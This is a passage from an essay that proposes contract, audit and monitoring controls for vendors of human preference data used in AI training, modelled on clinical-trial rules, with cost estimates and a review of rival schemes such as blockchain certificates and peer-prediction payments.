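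OpenAI gave a reason closer to quality. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had begun to wind down the work before Meta's investment because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. An earlier Forbes report of a wind-down supports this. But OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had signalled only a week earlier that the company intended to keep working with Scale. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had planned to keep a little of the work and changed its mind because of the deal.

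A vendor may honestly supply competent generalists when the buyer now wants physicists, which is different from supplying false data. OpenAI didn't accuse Scale of misrepresenting its annotators, and Scale accounted for only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

Laboratories have also acted quickly over other matters. Meta, for example, paused its work with Mercor after the 2026 breach. Meta's complaint that Sama fell short of its standards comes closest to a public dismissal over quality, but Sama disputed it and Meta published no evidence. Other buyers can't learn much from such cases. By contrast, when the FDA rejected Synapse's studies, it published a letter explaining their faults, so Synapse's other clients knew what to look for.

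A vendor that cuts its quality checks and lowers its price may also win customers for some time before any of them notices bad data. A laboratory that can get oncologists from only one vendor may keep buying from it even after noticing the bad data.

### Auditors paid by the company they audit

A vendor could try to reassure its customers by hiring an outside auditor. Raptim hired one after the FDA questioned its data, and the auditor reported "no evidence of sample reuse and reanalysis in any of the studies examined". The FDA found that Raptim's response, including the audit report, didn't fully describe which documents and systems the review had covered or explain the matching results.

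The auditor may have been honest but looked in the wrong place. However, a company that hires its own auditor can choose one with a reputation for leniency, set a narrow scope and switch auditors after a bad report. The same conflict of interest applies to SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, though professional rules and the fear of losing accreditation restrain the firms that issue them.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test changes to this system in a trial of 473 plants. For about half of them, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. In the second year, it also paid them for accuracy.

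Under the old system, auditors commonly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

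The result applies best to facts a second auditor can check, such as an annotator's medical licence or the number of judgements a vendor deleted, and less well to preference comparisons.

Audits commissioned by a trial's sponsor avoid the worst of the conflict of interest, because the sponsor, rather than the contract research organization being audited, chooses and pays the auditor. But the sponsor may not want bad news. A drug company that has already announced a launch date has a reason to accept a favorable report, and so does an AI laboratory that has already trained its model on the data.

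## A set of controls for preference-data vendors

A laboratory should agree on most of the checks before it buys any data, because once it has trained its model, it has an incentive to play down any problems an auditor finds. The controls proposed here are meant to make that early agreement possible. They adapt clinical rules to preference data, but no regulator or standards body has issued them, and nobody has tested them as a set.

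Buyers already have practical reasons to want firmer contracts. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, commissioned human data while working at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. His book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a "recurring unfortunate pattern" in which data companies did not deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

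Each of the five claims that a buyer takes on trust needs its own control.

| Claim | Clinical control it copies | Record needed | Check | Who checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator is the person named | Log of delegated tasks | Register of coded identities | Identity checks during work, and a sample of the names behind the codes | Vendor, then auditor | Other annotators redo the work at the vendor's expense |
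| The annotator has the stated qualifications | Evidence of qualifications before the trial | Who confirmed each degree or licence, and when | Calls to a sample of universities and licensing boards | Auditor | Vendor rechecks everyone the same recruiter approved |
| The annotator judged without AI | Centralised monitoring | First choices, with times | Search for pairs of annotators who agree too often | Vendor and laboratory | Vendor hears the annotator's explanation, then replaces any copied work |
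| The annotator followed the current guidelines | Numbered protocol versions | Version each annotator had open | Agreement on shared comparisons, and a reading of some disputed ones | Vendor, then adjudicators | Laboratory rewrites the guideline, or vendor retrains the annotator |
| The vendor reports honestly | Direct access to source records | Copies or hashes of first choices, and a log of removals | Comparison of the delivered file with the first choices | Auditor | Laboratory withholds payment and audits earlier batches |

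The check for AI use is the weakest of these because it can catch people who copy answers from the same chatbot but will miss someone whose chatbot nobody else uses.

### Terms of the contract

The contract includes a schedule of the duties the vendor takes on, such as confirming annotators' degrees, answering their questions and redoing rejected work. The laboratory keeps every duty the schedule leaves out, as a drug company does when it hires a contractor to run a trial. If nobody was assigned to check that the annotation software displays whole answers, the laboratory can't blame the vendor if annotators saw only half of each answer.

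The vendor names every subcontractor before it starts work and requires it to accept the same terms, including access for the auditor. Each judgement carries a code for the company that supplied it.

The buyer and the vendor set the tolerance limits in advance and agree on which faults are serious. A lent account, a hidden subcontractor or a deleted judgement would be serious, but a batch that arrives a day late would not. Sponsors of clinical trials should likewise decide which departures from the protocol are important, according to the European Medicines Agency's edition of Good Clinical Practice.

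The laboratory also holds back a fifth of the price until the audit is finished. In the earlier example, the laboratory had only a 5% chance of discovering the subcontractor's script, so only a penalty above $1.66 million would have made hiding it unprofitable. If shared comparisons and audits raise the chance to 50%, which is a guess, a penalty above $166,000 is enough. The example order would cost about $1.1 million if annotators' pay makes up three quarters of the price, as it roughly does at Mercor, so the laboratory would hold back about $220,000, which is more than the $166,000 needed.

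### Controls during the work

The vendor keeps a register with a row for each annotator that shows their code, evidence of their qualifications, and the tasks and dates the vendor has approved. The names stay with the vendor. The annotation software opens a task only for annotators listed for it in the register.

The laboratory numbers each version of the guidelines, and the software records which version an annotator had open. The vendor pays annotators for the time they spend reading a new version. Under Good Clinical Practice, sponsors should likewise give investigators enough time to review the protocol.

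Every annotator judges some comparisons that colleagues also judge, and the vendor pairs people at random so that friends can't check each other.

Annotators can report a faulty guideline or a broken task, and the vendor pays them for the time this takes. The report goes to both the vendor and the laboratory staff who write the guidelines, and everyone on the project sees the answer. This would also help with scoring, which most of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found unclear.

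Annotators also get a paid appeal, decided by someone other than the accuser, before the vendor dismisses them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes agencies that check more than 10,000 contractors for AI use. At that scale, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of honest contractors would flag almost 200 of them. A vendor can keep its detection method secret, as on the OpenAI projects that Cox described, and still show the annotator the disputed work.

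### Controls after delivery

The laboratory appoints the auditor, who can see the original choices, the register and the log of removals, visit the vendor's premises, and talk to annotators without a manager present.

Several laboratories could instead pay into a fund that assigns auditors at random, much as the regulator did in the Gujarat pollution trial. An auditor could then compare hashes of the expert-written answers that one vendor sold to different laboratories. Matching hashes would show that the vendor had sold the same answer twice, although the vendor could avoid a match by changing a single comma.

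A vendor that finds bad data after delivery has to tell the laboratory within five working days which batches and annotator codes are affected. If it reports promptly, it pays only for replacing the work. If it hides the problem, it loses the fifth of the price that the laboratory held back, or repays that sum if the laboratory has already released it. The laboratory has to record which models it trained on which batches, or it can't act on the notice.

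With each major model, the laboratory publishes a short statement giving the number of human judgements, the agreement rate before removals, the share removed, any tolerance limits exceeded, and whether an independent auditor had access to the records. The statement doesn't need to include the guidelines. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that outsiders normally never see these, and that OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions, published in 2022, were later deleted. The contract has to permit the statement, because vendors' default terms often restrict what a buyer can release.

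### The example order from contract to delivery

Suppose the example order of 100,000 comparisons includes enough medical and tax questions to justify every control. Lambert describes a contract worth about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and this order can follow the same timetable. The order's annotators earn about $8.33 per comparison, which is within Lambert's estimate that one human preference costs about $1 to more than $10.

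Before work starts, the vendor fills in 500 register entries, and the vendor and buyer set two limits. Honest annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in earlier orders, so the vendor must investigate if agreement falls below 65% for the whole order or for any one supplier. It must also investigate if more than five annotators fail an individual test, which would happen by chance in fewer than one order in 50 if every annotator were honest.

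In the first two weeks, each annotator judges 40 shared comparisons, and about 61 people fall below the 60% cut-off. Colleagues then rejudge the rest of these people's work over the next four weeks. After that, about nine annotators who choose at random and two honest ones remain below the cut-off.

The 11 people flagged exceed the threshold of five, so the vendor has to look for a common cause before it dismisses anyone. It checks whether the 11 share a recruiter, a subject or an old version of the guidelines, and offers each of them an appeal. If the two honest people got the most ambiguous prompts, the vendor keeps them. Nobody has to redo the nine random choosers' 1,800 comparisons, because colleagues have already judged every one. The tenth random chooser is not detected, which leaves about 100 wrong choices, or 0.1% of the order.

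Agreement for the whole order is about 67%, which is within the limit. If the vendor had used the subcontractor with the script, that subcontractor's agreement rate would have been about 59%. The laboratory would then reject the subcontractor's 20,000 comparisons, and the vendor would have to pay about $150,000 for new judgements on the 18,000 that nobody had rejudged.

Annotators disagree on about 3,300 of the 10,000 comparisons in the first round of checks. Having a specialist read all 3,300 would cost about $220,000 at $400 an hour, the rate PYMNTS reported for civil rights attorneys. Adjudicators therefore read a random sample of 300, and the laboratory keeps both votes on the rest.

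The auditor checks 59 register entries, traces 299 delivered choices back to their first records, interviews 20 annotators and recalculates the agreement rates. If all 299 choices match their first records, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the vendor altered less than about 1% of the file.

All the prices and amounts of time in the table are assumptions.

| Control | Amount | Assumed price | Cost | Share of annotators' pay |
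|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of duties | 20 hours of a lawyer's time | $400 an hour | $8,000 | 1.0% |
| Register | 500 entries, 15 minutes each | $50 an hour | $6,250 | 0.8% |
| Reading new guidelines | 500 people, 1 hour each | $50 an hour | $25,000 | 3.0% |
| Shared comparisons | 19,800 extra judgements | $8.33 each | $165,000 | 19.8% |
| Adjudication | 300 disputes, 10 minutes each | $400 an hour | $20,000 | 2.4% |
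| Error reports and appeals | 200 reports and 11 appeals, 144 hours in all | $50 an hour | $7,200 | 0.9% |
| Audit | 100 hours | $200 an hour | $20,000 | 2.4% |
| Total | | | $251,450 | 30.2% |

The total is about 23% of the assumed $1.1 million price, excluding the one-off cost of adapting the software. The largest item pays for the extra judgements, which the laboratory can also use for training.

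This is still far too much to spend on catching ten annotators who choose at random. The laboratory could offset their random choices by buying about 4% more comparisons for about $34,000. Catching random choosers would justify the cost of the full set of controls only if they made up about 15% of annotators. The laboratory would then need 38% more comparisons, costing roughly $320,000, and the cost of the controls would rise to about the same amount because the vendor would have more people to recheck.

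### Matching the controls to the risk

Good Clinical Practice tells sponsors to avoid unnecessary complexity, procedures and data collection, and a laboratory should do the same. An order for ratings of tone or layout needs only disclosure of subcontractors, numbered guidelines, a way to report errors and about 2,000 shared comparisons. For an order the size of the example, these controls cost about $47,000, equal to 6% of annotators' pay.

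A sample of 2,000 shared comparisons is enough to reveal a widespread problem but too small to identify a bad annotator. If 15% of annotators chose at random, agreement would fall from 68% to about 63%, and the sample would usually show the drop. An ordinary order for general answers can therefore start with the same 2,000 comparisons, plus the register, and move to individual checks only if agreement falls below the limit. The auditor can visit the vendor once a year instead of examining every order. The agreement check works only if the laboratory has a reliable figure for normal agreement, since harder prompts also lower the rate.

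Safety-critical data gets every control, and a larger share of it is judged twice. Suppose 50 specialists, paid $400 an hour, judge 5,000 comparisons about drug doses. Their pay is about $333,000, and having every comparison judged a second time costs the same again. Each specialist then judges 200 comparisons that a colleague also judges, which is enough to tell careful work from random choices. Because a wrong dose could kill someone, the checks are worth buying even though together they cost more than the original order.

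### Objections

Preferences have no right answers, so shared comparisons could enforce majority taste. Most of the controls avoid this problem because they concern facts, such as who did the work and whether the vendor deleted any of it. But an honest annotator with unusual tastes could fail the 60% cut-off, and an appeal won't always succeed. If a laboratory is buying a range of tastes, it should drop the cut-off and use repeated questions and a few obvious gold questions. Expert review would be difficult, because an expert may have to inspect hundreds of choices per annotator, as Liu and colleagues found in *How Humans Help LLMs*. A company that could afford this could hire the experts as annotators, but their work would also need checking.

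Vendors and laboratories may also worry about trade secrets. The auditor can read records at the vendor's office without taking copies, and the public statement contains rates instead of prompts or guidelines. The auditor would still learn how several rival laboratories train their models, so they would have to trust one more outsider. Some laboratories may reasonably keep their most sensitive projects in-house.

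Late data is worth less because laboratories want comparisons of answers from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one. Lambert says teams want to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week, and expect to throw away more of the early batches. The first round of shared comparisons fits into those early weeks. Five people can fill in the register in three or four days, and the audit can continue after training starts. The main delay is to the work that needs rechecking, which comes from 61 people and makes up about 12% of the order.

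Small vendors have a stronger complaint, because the schedule and the audit together cost $28,000, which is 3% of annotators' pay on the example order but 67% on an order of 5,000 comparisons at the same rates. Standard contract terms would help, and the laboratory should pay for the audit. It should also accept a vendor's existing quality system if that system is adequate, as the clinical standard allows. Withholding a fifth of the price could leave a small vendor unable to pay its annotators, so the laboratory should withhold less from such companies. Lambert observes that vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a small, new laboratory may not be able to get these terms at all.

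The objection about surveillance is serious because vendors already watch their workers closely. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Mercor worker called Katya who had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Most of the proposed controls examine workers' choices rather than their screens, so a vendor could adopt them and stop taking screenshots and recording keystrokes. Where a worker's identity matters, the vendor would still need some identity checks during the work.

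A vendor could also misuse some of the new records, for example by turning the time taken on each comparison into a speed target, so the contract should forbid using those times to set pay. Other records would be useful for research. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that data on workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually unavailable, so researchers studying whether strain changes people's choices have to rely on indirect signs. The vendor could supply averages for each batch rather than a diary for each person.

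AI feedback could make much of this unnecessary. Lambert puts the price of one AI judgement at less than a cent, so AI could judge the whole example order for under $1,000. As a rule of thumb, he describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI preference data as less noisy but more biased. Random errors only weaken a preference, while biased ones can reverse it, which is a reason to keep some human data. However, the difference in bias is less clear-cut than this rule suggests, because Lambert also warns that human preference data can reward flattery, long answers or an appealing opening.

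Some studies he cites found the best results when AI judged most items and people judged the hard ones. If laboratories work this way, they will buy fewer human judgements but rely more on each one, so the controls for small groups of specialists will matter more. The controls for style ratings may become irrelevant.

A vendor might also use AI for the second judgements on shared comparisons, because it would cost under $100 instead of $83,000. Annotators would then score best by copying the AI, which is one of the things the check is meant to catch.

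### Where the clinical comparison fails

Good Clinical Practice protects patients as well as data. Preference projects have no patients, so ethics committees and reports of side effects have no direct counterpart. The people at risk are the annotators and the model's future users, whom nobody can identify in advance. A laboratory can fairly argue that a careless rating of tone doesn't justify giving anyone the powers that drug inspectors have.

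A drug company also has to submit its results to a regulator before it can sell the drug, so it has a strong reason to keep good records and choose a reliable contractor. A laboratory can release a model without showing its preference data to anyone. The proposed controls therefore depend on the laboratory wanting to know about problems, because it could sign a template contract and never send an auditor.

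Bad preference data is also harder to withdraw than bad trial data. A sponsor can repeat a rejected trial, but a laboratory that has mixed a bad batch with other data may have to retrain the model. Even good data doesn't guarantee a good model. Lambert notes that outsiders can't check whether a model reflects the instructions that annotators followed, and calls the link between data and behaviour "largely unaudited".

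### Rival proposals

#### In-house annotation

A laboratory could employ annotators itself. It would then know who they are and what they have studied, and no vendor could hide a subcontractor from it. Annotators could ask the people who wrote the guidelines what an instruction means.

The example order takes about 16,700 hours, which would require 93 employees working 30 hours a week for six weeks. The laboratory would have to find them more work afterwards or lay them off, and it might need chemists the following month. Each employee would supply more than 1,000 comparisons, so one careless person would do five times as much damage as in the original order. Employees also have different tastes, and even OpenAI's researchers often disagreed in its 2020 summarisation project. In-house work makes most sense for secret or safety-critical projects that continue all year.

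#### Quality certificates on a blockchain

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan et al., 2026) proposes a market for annotations that no single company controls. Three to five people typically label each item, and each commits to an answer before seeing the others. AI models check the labels for consistency, and hidden questions with known answers test the annotators. The system then records a quality score on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Annotators put down a deposit and can lose some of it for poor work.

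The ledger would stop a vendor from quietly changing a label later, but sending the laboratory a daily hash would do the same and is much simpler. Neither can show that a person made the original choice. Having three to five people judge every comparison would also raise total annotator pay on the example order from $833,000 to between $2.5 million and $4.2 million.

The penalties may also be too weak. In a worked example for people who audit AI reasoning, Huang and colleagues set a reward of 6 for a correct vote and a penalty of 8 that applies to at most half of wrong votes. An honest auditor who is right 70% of the time gains 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3 per item, while one who always votes wrongly loses 4. But someone who guesses is right half the time and gains 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 × 0.5 = 1 for almost no effort. Those figures would make random choosing profitable if applied to annotation.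 Larger penalties would fix this, but they would cost honest annotators more when their tastes differ, and people on low pay may not be able to afford a deposit.

#### Payment for honest answers

A vendor could instead pay annotators more for honest work. The simplest scheme adds a bonus for passing a test on gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* shows that this works less well than it seems, because as the test gets longer and more accurate, annotators can reduce their effort to just above what passing requires with less risk of failing.

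In theory, pay that rises steadily with an annotator's score works better than a pass-or-fail bonus. Liu and colleagues calculated how far each contract falls short of an ideal one in which the company can see the annotator's effort directly. With n test items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n when pay rises steadily, but only to 1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus. Going from 25 to 100 items would therefore remove about 75% of the shortfall with steadily rising pay and about 58% with the bonus.

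*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) describes a way to reward honest annotators without gold questions, by comparing their choices with those of other annotators. Suppose Ana compares answers A and B and says A is better. If she is right, a third answer, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Ben compares C with B, and Cara compares C with A. Ana earns a bonus if she and Ben both chose the first answer in their pair, or both chose the second. She pays a penalty if her choice matches Cara's in the same way. Someone who chooses at random gains nothing on average. If the others are honest, Ana earns most by being honest too.

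The scheme worked reasonably well on real data about people's tastes in sushi and music, where people still had a stronger incentive to report honestly than falsely. But it can require up to six times as many comparisons, and everyone would earn the same if they all reversed their answers. It also assumes that people form their own opinions. If Ana, Ben and Cara all copy a chatbot that ranks the answers consistently, they will probably earn more than honest people, whose choices are less consistent.

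Whether a scoring scheme rewards honesty also depends on how the vendor converts scores into pay. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains that such schemes usually guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score. That is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score. If a vendor pays a bonus only above a threshold, an annotator whose honest score would fall just short may do better with a riskier strategy. Zhang and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee but find that no existing scheme naturally provides it without strong assumptions. Schemes that stop annotators from gaining by misreporting can also reduce the quality of the final model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

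A vendor could still test a small bonus that rises steadily with scores on clear gold questions, alongside the other controls.
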